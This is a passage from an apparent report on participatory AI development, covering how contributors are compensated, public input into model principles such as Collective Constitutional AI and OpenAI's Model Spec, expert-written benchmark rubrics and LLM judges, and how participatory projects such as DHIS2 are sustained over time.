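Some communities have tried to keep track of research requests. *Beyond the Individual* (2025) describes online communities that ask researchers to register proposals in advance and that keep a public page on each study, with its timeline, funding and sample size. Members can see how much research the community is already supporting before they agree to more. *Approaches, achievements, challenges, and lessons learned* describes an advisory board of political, religious, traditional and other community leaders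 that health researchers set up in Soweto, a heavily studied part of Johannesburg. There is little evidence on how well either approach reduces fatigue, and leaders on a board may have their own reasons for approving requests.

A shared list of requests would take the hospital little work to keep, and it could stop two departments from asking the same nurse the same questions in one month. The organisers should also tell people what came of their last contribution before asking for another. The Kenyan academic thought that people were tired partly because they never saw any results.

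### What people get in return

#### Hourly pay

The simplest way to compensate participants is to pay them by the hour. This recognises that participation is work and allows some people to take part who could not afford to do it for free. All 18 experts who typed dialogues for the teaching chatbot were paid, but they also mentioned curiosity about AI and loyalty to the university as reasons for taking part. Their participation is therefore only weak evidence that pay persuades people to take part.

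Paying participants does not solve the other problems. The expert who worried about giving away tips and tricks was paid for them, and the experts who found the work repetitive were paid too. In Mosoriot, people who had received incentives were about as likely to report fatigue as those who had not, though only 35 people had received any. The clinicians in Ehsan and colleagues' study had very little interest in money.

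If the hospital pays the nurses only for the 90 minutes in the workshop, they do the reading and the final check for free. In the budget above, that would leave 15 of the 24 expert-hours unpaid.

It is hard to find out how often participants are paid. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers often leave out what people received for labelling data or judging outputs, particularly when they were evaluating a model. They point out that a missing figure does not mean that nobody was paid. Without such figures, a new project has little to go on when it sets its own rates.

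#### Authorship

Authorship gives people public credit, which an hourly payment does not. The team behind *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of what language models know in 91 languages, let people who contributed new exam questions choose between money and being named as a co-author. The money ranged from 50 cents per question for the smallest contributions to 70 cents for larger ones, with small bonuses for difficult documents and a variety of subjects. Someone who supplied 400 questions from three subjects, without the bonus for difficult documents, would get

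400 × $0.50 × 1.10 = $220.

Whether that is good pay depends on how long a question takes. At two minutes each it comes to about $16.50 an hour, and at five minutes to $6.60. Beyond 2,000 questions, contributors received only $50 for each additional thousand, or five cents a question. Someone building an academic career may well value authorship more than the money. There are no figures on how many people chose authorship, though they would have been useful evidence of what contributors want.

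World Wide Dishes had no money to pay its contributors, but it recognised some of the people who did the most with authorship. Two ambassadors joined the core organisers in honour of their commitment, and other contributors could be named in the acknowledgements. This kind of credit is fair to a researcher, but a nurse or a grandmother who knows how to cook a particular dish has less use for a line in a conference paper, and a patient may not want to be named at all. Authorship also gives people no control over what others later do with the data.

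#### Rights over reuse

Experts who worry about giving away their knowledge are worried about losing control over its use, so the most direct answer is to agree on limits. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that consent forms should say whether a team will use contributions for training, evaluation or the finished product. They also propose licence-like agreements, which could restrict use to research or to one organisation, and they propose regular reviews where experts can see how their work has been used. When a team makes synthetic data from real contributions, the experts should help check it.

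Test cases are usually easier to withdraw from evaluation than from training. If a nurse withdraws ten test cases that the hospital used only for evaluation, the hospital can delete them from a file. If it has also trained a model on them, it may have to go back to an earlier version and train it again. A cautious nurse could therefore agree to evaluation and refuse training.

Restrictions have drawbacks too, because they make it harder to share a good rubric with another hospital that needs one, and somebody has to check that people follow them. World Wide Dishes used an open licence instead, but still had to spend a lot of time on rights because it could only give away pictures it was allowed to use. The suggestions for experts are reasonable responses to what one team's experts said, but nobody seems to have tested yet whether they make experts more willing to contribute or give them any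 real control.

#### The participation ledger

Mushkani's proposed ledger would combine several of these returns. Each entry would link a contribution to the changes it led to and record what the contributor agreed to, what they were paid and how others may use the contribution. A "capability voucher" would let an authorised representative of the community ask for a function to be paused, or allow it only if it passes certain tests. "Participation credits" would recognise contributions that remain useful after the workshop.

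Suppose a nurse writes a test for missing medicine warnings, and it catches the mistake again a year later when the hospital switches models. An hourly wage would have paid her once, for perhaps 20 minutes of work. Under the ledger, she would earn a credit, which the hospital could convert into money or something else at a rate agreed beforehand.

If the hospital gave credits only when a test found a mistake, people would earn nothing for a test that made the developers so careful that the mistake never came back. The proposal also allows credits for every scheduled run of a test, which avoids this problem but may encourage people to submit many trivial tests. To limit such gaming, Mushkani suggests caps, quality checks and random reviews. The records could also be used to watch participants, and people could feel pressured to take part for the money. To protect participants' privacy, the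 ledger could record credits under a pseudonym or for a whole group.

Most of the evidence so far concerns the need for such records. Only one of the four urban projects behind the design had reported its compensation terms in usable detail. The only test of the ledger itself checked that its data format can represent sample entries. It is not known whether organisations would honour the vouchers, what the credits would be worth, or how many hours the record-keeping would take.

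For one hospital with one program, a full ledger would probably cost more than it returned. The hospital can pay the nurses for all their hours, including preparation, and put the limits on reuse in a one-page agreement. Credits would make more sense if a supplier used the nurses' tests in forty hospitals, because the supplier would keep earning money from their work long after paying for the workshop.

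## Extending participation to large systems and many people

Suppose the supplier of the discharge-letter program sells it to forty hospitals. A workshop with six nurses could cover one hospital reasonably well. But the program now affects thousands of nurses and perhaps a million patients, and the supplier wants to maintain one prompt and one rubric for all of them. The underlying language model serves far more people, most of whom have nothing to do with hospitals.

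Participation depends on local detail, while companies build AI products once and sell them everywhere. Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, trace this conflict to three differences. Companies develop AI centrally, whereas participatory projects spread the work over many places. Companies calculate who their public is, for instance by drawing a sample, whereas participatory projects let people decide for themselves whether an issue concerns them. Companies tend to value public input for its benefit to the product, whereas the participatory tradition also values it for its own sake.

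Young and colleagues think these tensions can be resolved. They argue that participation needs its own investment, just as commercial AI grew because companies invested heavily in infrastructure. So far, teams have mostly responded by asking many more people, using stand-ins for people, or keeping participation local and giving communities control over only part of the system.

### Asking many more people

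#### Public votes become training principles

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called constitutional AI. The model produces pairs of responses, and an AI system picks the better response in each pair according to a written list of principles, the constitution. These choices are used to train the model further. The constitution is in ordinary language, so people who know nothing about training can help write it. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this with 1,002 American adults in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

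The sample matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not track race. The researchers left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

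The researchers turned these into a constitution in four steps:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements.
2. Software divided the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. It then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it.
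3. They took the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the result as a kind of majority rule, which is partly right, though the scoring does protect some minorities. Suppose the larger group has 65% of the participants, and 95% of that group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Then 79% of everyone agrees, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.50 ≈ 0.48 and the statement is excluded. This protects a minority only if it is big and distinctive enough to form a group. If one participant in a hundred is deafblind, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts,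 the score is still about 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school maths. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. Human raters found the models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution. The difference of 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, was barely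 statistically significant.

The public model also handled controversy differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But on survey questions about politics, the public model's answers matched the opinions of every American political group two to three percentage points less well. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People who want an impartial chatbot evidently don't need it to share their views, so copying the public's opinions would have produced a different model from asking the public for rules.

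Each participant's influence is harder to determine. The researchers did not measure how well the model followed each principle, a gap *C3AI* (2025) also points out. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Because there was only one model for each constitution, some of the difference in bias could be due to chance.

#### OpenAI's public input

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. It wanted processes that could run online, and each experiment had to include at least 500 people. For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) read the teams' reports and contacted members of six teams. Most teams had built variations on Polis to collect statements and look for agreement on general principles.

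People agree more easily on a principle when it is vague, but a vague principle gives a model less guidance. Moats and Ganguly give the example "The wisdom of elders is important", which American Republicans and Democrats might both accept but which doesn't help a chatbot with everyday tasks. One team, Case Law for AI, instead asked people to choose between responses to specific situations, such as a guest refusing to leave someone's apartment. The team varied details such as the location, because the right advice may depend on them. The hospital could do the same by showing people letters for a patient who lives alone and for the same patient in a care home.

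The results did not bind OpenAI. Most of the teams Moats and Ganguly contacted were happy with the programme and said that OpenAI had not tried to steer them. Many also had the impression that OpenAI was not very interested in the results. Marci Harris, of the civic technology organisation Popvox, said such exercises are "market research" if nothing is at stake.

OpenAI's later work led to changes in its Model Spec, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI first ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. It then reported the changes in *Collective alignment* (August 2025). For that study, about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, explained their choices and wrote their own rubric criteria.

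A model applied the Spec to the same responses, and the researchers compared its rankings with those of the participants, who had not read the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the model, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read what people had written and suggested changes. In the other, a model searched for patterns and tested which new rules would bring the Model Spec closer to people's rankings. The researcher noticed that in one conversation people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but the researcher's method can't extend to hundreds of thousands of rankings because no one could read them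 all.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. Some clarified wording that people had in effect agreed with, and others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. It was less likely to change rules that were higher in the Spec's hierarchy. A review was reasonable because people who rank single responses are not thinking about whether a permissive rule could allow large-scale political manipulation. Still, nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

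This is consultation on Delgado and colleagues' scale, although the participants had more effect than those in many small consultation projects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, mentions that the company is still investing in collective alignment. There seem to be no published results from a later round.

#### Rubrics from hundreds of professionals

A representative sample of the public cannot reliably judge whether an answer about tax law is correct, so developers also pay professionals to write large benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing models. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

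Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, did something similar with 182 professionals in law and finance. Each expert wrote questions based on their own work or on what clients ask them, with 10 to 30 criteria per question. They gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10, where negative weights take points away, for example if an answer discusses an irrelevant section of the tax code. A second expert reviewed each task. Independent experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria they checked.

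The newer benchmarks use experts somewhat differently. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a language model drafted each rubric and an expert revised it. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, had experts check criteria for mistakes, gaps and valid solutions the rubric had missed.

| Benchmark | Experts | Tasks | Criteria | Criteria per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (2025) | 262 | 5,000 | 48,562 | 185 |
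| PRBench (2025) | 182 | 1,100 | 19,356 | 106 |
| XpertBench (2026) | over 1,000 | 1,346 | about 23,000 | about 20 |
| OfficeTown (2026) | 71 | 1,051 candidates | 32,274 | 455 |

The figure for OfficeTown is probably so high because checking a criterion is quicker than writing one. The benchmark kept 406 of the candidate tasks, 12 of which had a model's review but no recorded expert feedback.

Figures for working hours are much rarer. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial work, puts the time to build a rubric from scratch at about four hours per task. With a median of 43 criteria per rubric, that is about five and a half minutes per criterion. At that rate, PRBench would have needed about 1,800 hours and HealthBench about 4,500, or $180,000 and $450,000 at the $100 an hour used earlier for experts' time. The real figures could be very different, since some criteria need research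 and others take a minute. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, calls the cost of expert-written criteria prohibitive and gives it as the reason for automated methods.

Experts can save time by writing fewer criteria or reusing them. *APEX-Agents* (2026) averages about four criteria per task because its experts included only what a complete answer must have. FinProBench starts with a general rubric for each professional role and adapts it to each task. About 60–70% of the criteria carry over, which reduces the time per task to about 35 minutes.

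Even hundreds of experts leave out a lot. HealthBench doesn't cover guidelines specific to China, so *ClinConsensus* uses 2,500 cases based on Chinese practice. Experts also judge by professional standards, so physicians will probably miss some of what patients care about, just as the dietitians' criteria differed from their clients'. XpertBench drew about 61% of its contributors from China's leading research institutions and elite specialist universities, which are not typical workplaces.

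Developers may use the scores from these experts' rubrics to decide what to improve. Akyürek and colleagues note that some researchers also use rubrics as a reward in training, in which case a lawyer's criterion could affect the model more directly than a vote on Polis. The lawyer still has no say in what the company does with the criterion or whether it releases the model.

### Using proxies

A proxy is a person, dataset or model that stands in for absent stakeholders. Delgado and colleagues found that teams used human and algorithmic proxies when they wanted more participation than their time and money allowed. Language models make proxies much cheaper, because one model can score outputs in place of an expert or answer questions in place of a patient. These tasks are very different, and the scoring is much easier to test.

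#### LLM judges tested against experts

Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models, all from 2025, apply expert-written rubrics to answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for as much agreement as chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If both raters mark half of the criteria as met, chance agreement is 50%, and agreeing on 80% of the criteria gives a kappa of 0.6.

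Agreement between the two experts was 0.59. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini averaged 0.61 and 0.60 with the experts, so they agreed with an expert about as often as another expert did. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.54. The first two models' result is stronger than GPT-4o's with the community rubrics for pictures, probably in part because these criteria concerned text and had to include everything a rater needs to know.

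But a kappa of 0.6 still leaves a fair amount of disagreement. PRBench adds up weighted points over many criteria, so some of the judge's mistakes cancel out. Those mistakes would matter more for a discharge letter that has to pass every criterion. If two nurses also disagree about a criterion, the hospital should settle what the criterion means before concluding that the judge is wrong.

In *Xpertbench*, the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before it scored an answer, the researchers gave it GPT-5's answer to the same task as an example, with experts' scores and their reasons for them. The researchers then checked how often the judge and the experts preferred the same answer. The rate of agreement was 52 percentage points higher than the rate of disagreement, which means the judge and the experts agreed 76% of the time if there were no ties. Agreement was higher than for a judge without the example,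 but the examples took so much expert labour that the researchers prepared them for only 245 of the 1,346 tasks.

Judges also have biases that have little to do with expertise. They may favour answers from their own model, which is one reason *ProfBench* collected expert ratings for more than 7,000 pairs of answers and criteria. Answer length can also affect their scores, so *InclusionMed* (2026) uses length-adjusted scores when it tests models on HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions.

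Current models probably judge better than the ones tested. However, all of these tests gave the judge criteria that experts had written or revised. They are good evidence that a model can save nurses from scoring fifty thousand letters, but they provide little evidence about whether it could have decided what the nurses wanted from a letter.

#### Simulated participants

A more ambitious proposal is to have a model play the participant. A team describes a person, such as a 78-year-old who lives alone and has just had heart surgery, and asks the model what that person would think of a letter. A simulated patient costs almost nothing and can answer repeated surveys at any time. The university chatbot team's synthetic dialogues were a related shortcut.

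William Agnew and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024) that replacing people in this way conflicts with the reasons for involving them, which include representation, inclusion and understanding. The objection holds even if a model predicts a patient's answer perfectly, because the patient would still have learned nothing about the program, could not refuse it and would have no promise to hold the hospital to.

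One reasonable reply is that many project teams only want information, and a good prediction may be enough for them. Another is that the alternative is often no participation at all. These replies support using simulations for tasks such as rehearsing a workshop or finding confusing sentences before real patients have to read them, but they don't justify telling the public that patients helped design the program. The first reply also depends on the predictions being good, and the evidence for that varies a lot with the kind of model.

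A model of a person is easiest to check when it learns from that person's own choices. WeBuildAI's personal models mostly predicted participants' new choices well, and participants could reject a model that did not represent them. When a language model imitates someone from a description, that person usually does not know about it and so cannot reject it.

In the Montréal research in *The urban right to AI*, small groups of residents, 12 in one study and 28 in another, judged pictures of streets. The project used residents' ratings to train a model that predicts how different social groups would see a street. It then applied the model to about 45,000 images to map the whole city, covering more streets than any workshop could. But residents agreed less about social qualities such as inclusivity than about some qualities that are easy to see, and a picture leaves out much of what makes a street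 welcoming. The maps are therefore more useful for deciding which streets to ask people about than for deciding what to build.

Simulations are likely to be weakest at finding problems that nobody expected, which is where participation is most useful. Moats and Ganguly held a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata, who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints about Western examples such as "The quick brown fox". The teachers did not mind that example, and one was more worried that students could start to predict the questions if teachers across the country used the same tool. A model trained on published criticism of AI might well have produced the complaint the researchers expected.

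Using AI to moderate discussions between real people is less drastic, but it can still affect who takes part. In one of the OpenAI-funded projects, people's satisfaction with the process depended on how much they already trusted AI. Moats and Ganguly suggest that sceptics may need a human moderator. Another team found its AI moderators too deferential to ask difficult follow-up questions.

### Keeping participation local

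In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) doubt that more people or better surveys will give communities much power over a general-purpose model. They reviewed how developers had used outside input, including ratings of responses, public rules and red teaming, in which outsiders look for ways to make a model fail. Nearly all of it left the decisions to the developer. They call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it.

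Participation in large models is difficult partly because a few organisations control them, and companies have little incentive to share that control. Even if a university or government were in charge, participants would still have to discuss abstractions, because a general-purpose model has no particular setting. Suresh and colleagues imagine asking a high-school teacher whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. The teacher could say much more about the risks of a tutoring program in their own classroom.

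They therefore propose three layers, named after the parts of a floor:

- The *foundation* is the general model. Its developer should still listen to outsiders, but communities do not control it.
- The *subfloor* belongs to a field such as health care or journalism. It can include shared data, tests, rules, complaint procedures and sometimes an adapted model. A charity, union, local government or similar body would own it.
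- The *surface* is a particular application, such as one hospital's discharge letters. The people it affects decide what it should do, and whether to have it at all.

The subfloor is the new part of the paper's proposal. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, doctors want software that transcribes conversations with patients and summarises them for the medical record. A single clinic would not have enough recordings to check whether the software works for every accent and dialect. Patient organisations could pool recordings from several communities, and each organisation could name the risks that worry it most. A clinic would start from the shared model and tests, add checks for its own patients, and could still decide not to use the software.

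In another case, a journalist has little chance of getting a company to stop training a foundation model on their articles without payment. A union could combine the claims of many writers, demand that the company remove their work, and negotiate a licence. This would resemble the agreements that Norwegian unions won in the 1970s and depend just as much on the union's bargaining power. In a third case, cardholders would report payments that a fraud detector had wrongly blocked, and working groups would look for patterns of discrimination. Participants would have influence mainly after the system was running, because card companies are reluctant to open their development to outsiders.

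Suresh and colleagues discussed each case with an expert in the field, but nobody has tried any of them. A project in Montréal comes closer to a real test. Over two years, *The urban right to AI* worked with 30 community organisations on a model that generates pictures of public spaces. The organisations contributed 634 concepts, which the project reduced to six criteria. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the researchers used the results to adapt Stable Diffusion XL, an existing image generator.

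At a later workshop, residents compared the adapted model's images with the original's. Of 2,100 judgements, 1,100 were neutral, 700 favoured the adapted model and 300 favoured the original. That is a modest gain for two years of work if better images were the only aim, but the project may also have produced things that other teams can reuse, such as the criteria and the comparisons.

#### What stays out of reach

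A community with its own subfloor still cannot decide what data the foundation model was trained on, whether the company should have built it, or when the company will withdraw it. An adapted model inherits the original's biases, which adaptation may not remove. Open models are of limited help because, although anyone can download one, few organisations can afford to train a large model or run it for many users. Ubuntu-AI, a platform for African artists, tries to address these limits by building its own collection of images, which developers would have to license and pay for. It was still exploratory when Suresh and colleagues described it.

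The subfloor also creates new problems. If the letters harm a patient, the hospital, the shared organisation and the model's developer could blame each other. Somebody has to decide which communities belong to a subfloor. A subfloor that covered a whole language might end up almost as centralised as the company. The subfloor's owners would also need people's time, and the people most at risk often have little to spare. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge these problems and leave most for future work.

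### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Depth | Representativeness | Cost | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public votes and surveys | Low: people vote on statements or rank prepared responses | Good for large groups, poor for small ones | OpenAI's grants paid $100,000 for a pilot with at least 500 people | Can reach the shared model, but the company decides |
| Expert-written rubrics | High on correctness | Professionals only | Perhaps thousands of expert-hours | Set the test and sometimes the training reward |
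| LLM judges | None of their own; they apply other people's criteria | Depends on who wrote the rubric | Low per output, plus expert time for checking | Can affect every version that the team tests |
| Simulated participants | Shallow, and weak on surprises | Uncertain | Very low | The team can ignore them without anyone noticing |
| Local layers | High | Good for the communities that take part | Years of work in the Montréal project | Strong over the application, weak over the shared model |

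The ratings are rough, because nobody has compared these approaches on the same system, but they suggest that a bigger sample will not solve every problem. If one person in a thousand is deafblind, a representative sample of 1,000 adults includes one deafblind person on average, and about a third of such samples include none. A team that needs to know what deafblind people want has to seek them out, as it would in a local project.

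Combining the approaches makes more sense than choosing one. The forty hospitals could set up a joint group of nurses and patients to take charge of a shared rubric, with each hospital adding criteria for its own wards and patients. If each hospital needs 30 criteria and 20 can be shared, roughly the proportion shared across FinProBench's tasks, the hospitals would write 20 shared criteria and 400 local ones instead of 1,200 separate ones. An LLM judge could apply the criteria once nurses had checked its scoring on each one. A survey could ask a large sample of patients about matters that affect everyone, such as the length of the letters.

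The supplier could still refuse to use the rubric. A joint group would have more power to insist than six nurses, because it could advise all forty hospitals not to renew their contracts until the program passed its tests. It would have much less power over the developer of the underlying model, for which even forty hospitals are probably a small customer.

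## Keeping participation going after the first workshops

The joint group from the forty hospitals could hold the supplier to its tests only as long as someone kept organizing meetings. Models would change, nurses would leave, and new kinds of mistakes would appear long after the group had finished its first rubric. Earlier projects suggest that keeping such a group going is much harder than starting it.

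### What became of the early projects

Clement, Griffiths and van den Besselaar (1992), in *Participatory Design Projects*, looked back at projects from the late 1970s to 1991. They collected 25 reports from a series of conferences on computers and work, wrote to one author of each and received 15 replies. They then studied the ten most substantial projects, including UTOPIA. Clement and van den Besselaar published a journal version, *Participative design projects, a retrospective view*, in 1993.

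The software often lasted longer than the participation. In most of the projects that had set out to build a system, people went on using it afterwards. The German researcher Peter Mambrey was surprised to learn that software he had helped develop was still running years later. But users stopped participating actively wherever the "animators" had left. These were the people, mostly researchers, who had got others involved and kept them going. Siv Friis, who ran two Swedish projects, reported that the old organisation of work came back "the minute most of the research projects stopped".

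Some Norwegian projects did better. They had made continuing the work a main goal, and it did continue, sometimes in ways the researchers had not expected. At a Canadian university, a strike led to a training programme modelled on an earlier project with secretaries, but the programme still depended on one of the people who had started that project.

Clement and colleagues do not count how many of the ten projects kept participation going, and nobody had followed up any of the projects in depth. The researchers were also reporting on their own work, which makes the successes they report a little doubtful. But it also makes the main finding, that the projects' effects wore off, more believable, since few people would invent that about their own project.

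One of the ten, the Florence project, closely resembles the discharge letters case. Researchers and nurses at a Norwegian hospital built a pilot system that gave the nurses daily information about their patients. It ran until the machine crashed the following year. The nurses wanted it back and the researchers pressed the vendor to repair it, but the vendor never did, although its contract required it to. Clement and colleagues blame this partly on the nurses' weak position in the hospital and on the project's isolation from senior managers.

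### Why participation stops

#### The grant ends

When Friis's projects ended, users lost access to the equipment, so they could not have kept making prototypes even if they had wanted to. AI projects have a similar problem. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) reports that 55% of AI-for-social-impact projects have less than $250,000 in funding. One researcher interviewed for it said that a deployment may be just enough for a paper, while maintaining the system takes a lot of engineering that academics do not always value. Another hoped that partners would become convinced enough to maintain the system themselves. This helps explain why three of the five researchers in the recruitment study had handed over tools that were no longer in use. One of them told Kim and colleagues that the short-term nature of the work was "arguably broken".

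#### The person who knew everybody leaves

Student turnover makes it hard to keep university projects going, and students often take their contacts with them when they leave. Barreda, Diaz Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *Community-driven data science practices*, describe how fragile such a contact can be. A mathematician wanted to work with a community in Providence, Rhode Island, near where she had grown up. The partnership began through a family connection that would have been hard to plan for. Her sister, who worked in the environmental field there, arranged a lunch with the director of a charity that restores the local river.

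The charity's own programme, Nuevas Voces, trains emerging leaders in a neighbourhood that often floods. It became less dependent on particular people after its first year, when two participants began helping to run it. They later co-wrote the paper. This is close to Clement and colleagues' recommendation that users gradually take over the animators' role.

Keeping participation going takes deliberate effort, because both sides easily fall back into their usual roles. Friis found it hard to "let go of the reins". One user in her project said the researchers were the experts, so "who are we to dispute your decisions". If the hospital's developers always write the agenda and explain the test results, the nurses will probably be just as unprepared to continue without them.

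#### Participants see no result

Mushkani examined the records of an urban AI project in which people attended workshops, wrote prompts and labelled images. The records show that the project used the labels for training and evaluation. But nobody could use the records to trace a particular comment to a particular change in the system, so participants could not have found out whether the workshop had made any difference.

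Such people would probably be less willing to come back, and the Kenyan academic's remark about research fatigue supports this. But no study of AI projects seems to have measured how many people drop out for this reason.

#### The models change first

Companies usually replace a model about once a year, so a group that meets annually might discuss a different model every time. This cause has less evidence than the others, since no one seems to have documented a project that ended because its model changed. More likely, the project appears to continue while its findings go out of date. For example, a nurse's opinion of twenty letters from an old model soon loses its value, but her test for missing medicine warnings can be rerun on the new one.

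#### Nobody has to act

The hospital could keep funding the project, and keep its organiser and nurses involved, but still ignore everything the nurses said. Florence, a hospital project from the 1980s, shows what can happen when participants have no powerful ally. AI companies have more money than Florence did, but the people who organise participation there say their participants also lack powerful allies.

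### Participation inside AI companies

For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees mostly approved of public participation, and some felt their companies had an obligation to it. But when the researchers asked which methods they had used, most instead listed methods they had heard of. The most common method was consultation, usually with experts rather than members of the public.

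The interviewees said that participation was expensive and its benefits were hard to quantify, so it lost out to other work, such as making language models more truthful. They also said it was unclear whose job it was, and that the company did not reward those who took it on. Staff who wanted to involve people to reduce bias often had to present it to colleagues as a way to increase revenue. One interviewee thought shareholders would not complain if the company did no participation.

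Projects with enough funding could still go wrong. One interviewee felt under pressure to produce the result the company wanted, and recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Another had brought members of the public together to discuss the possible benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company did not find it useful. Product teams got clear answers more easily because participants could picture how the product would affect them.

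Groves and colleagues conclude that participation in these companies gave participants no power to decide and had little lasting effect. They interviewed only twelve people, some of whom may have kept quiet about confidential projects. But most of the interviewees were already interested in the subject, so if they knew of few examples, their colleagues probably knew of even fewer.

#### What has changed since 2023

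Nobody seems to have repeated these interviews, so the evidence for change comes mostly from what companies have chosen to publish. Companies have become more open about participation. Anthropic's public constitution and OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec also had visible effects, though the companies still made the final decisions. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed could not report such effects.

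According to Tech Policy Press, speakers at a symposium in Paris in February 2025 questioned whether Meta's governance team could turn its large experiments into meaningful change. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, reported that it was hard to find people inside firms who would champion participation. This suggests that it was still unclear whose job participation was. Volunteers ran the symposium on a budget of under $5,000, in a week when technology companies held many lavish receptions.

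In a project with Microsoft Research, participating organisations wrote their own data licences, which could outlast the workshops. The project, described in *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026), involved three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or vision impairments. Each was paid under contract for its time and agreed to put together a set of 400 annotated photographs of its community for training and testing AI. To license the pictures, the organisations started from standard Creative Commons clauses and added conditions, for example on which sectors may use the pictures and how they must represent people.

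A licence still applies after the researchers leave, so it is more durable than a promise to listen. But the organisations worried about enforcing it. They would first have to notice that a company had misused a picture, and people with disabilities already have a long history of seeing their images circulate without permission. The licences also cover only the pictures and give the organisations no say over Microsoft's models.

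### Three networks that lasted

Some participatory efforts have continued for years, though they look quite different from a series of workshops about one product.

| | DHIS2 | Masakhane | Data Against Feminicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1994 | 2018 | 2019 |
| Funding | Aid agencies and foundations, and since 2026 voluntary fees | Little institutional money at first, now foundations and technology companies | Unclear |
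| Members | Governments, 24 local support groups, donors | Researchers and speakers of African languages | Activists and civil society groups |
| Ownership | Free software, with countries owning their own systems | Open language resources, with a foundation behind the central team | Free tools, with activists collecting their own data |
| Participants' work | Running and adapting national systems | Collecting data, doing research, building models | Recording killings, helping to design tools |
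| Situation in 2026 | Large and growing, but short of money for the core software | Growing, with large grants | Active in late 2025, uncertain since |

#### DHIS2

DHIS2, free software that governments use to collect and analyse health data, has kept people involved for three decades. It came out of HISP, a programme that began in South Africa after apartheid and that the University of Oslo now coordinates. Most of DHIS2 is ordinary software, though it now includes AI tools that predict diseases affected by the climate. According to the HISP Centre's *Strategy Update 2026-2028*, the HISP network has 24 local groups in Africa, Asia, the Middle East, Europe and the Americas, which help countries run their own systems. Roland, Sanner and colleagues (2017) argue in *P for Platform* that the software's architecture and this network together make participation possible on this scale.

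Steady public money has helped a great deal. The Norwegian aid agency Norad has funded the work since 1994, and other donors joined from 2013 onward. Partners invested more than $21 million in 2022, according to the University of Oslo's *HISP Strategy*. Norad's latest agreement provides about $10 million for 2024 to 2028 (HISP Centre, *Norad and HISP continue decades-long collaboration with new 5-year agreement*, 2024).

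Cuts in foreign aid have since put both the national systems and the core software at risk, as the HISP Centre's *DHIS2 Investors Unite in Support of LMIC Information Systems* (2025) acknowledges. Donors have also moved money towards individual countries' systems, leaving a funding gap for the shared software they all need. In May 2026 the network introduced a voluntary annual fee, announced in the HISP Centre's *HISP Launches DHIS2 Shared Services Fee to Strengthen Long-Term Platform Sustainability* (2026). Those who pay get a formal voice in planning the software. The HISP Centre's *Sustaining DHIS2 Together* recommends $5,000 to $30,000 for each system a public body runs, depending on the country's income.

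The fee is unlikely to replace the donors. National governments in 76 countries use DHIS2. If each paid $10,000 for three systems, the fee would raise

76 × 3 × $10,000 = $2.28 million a year.

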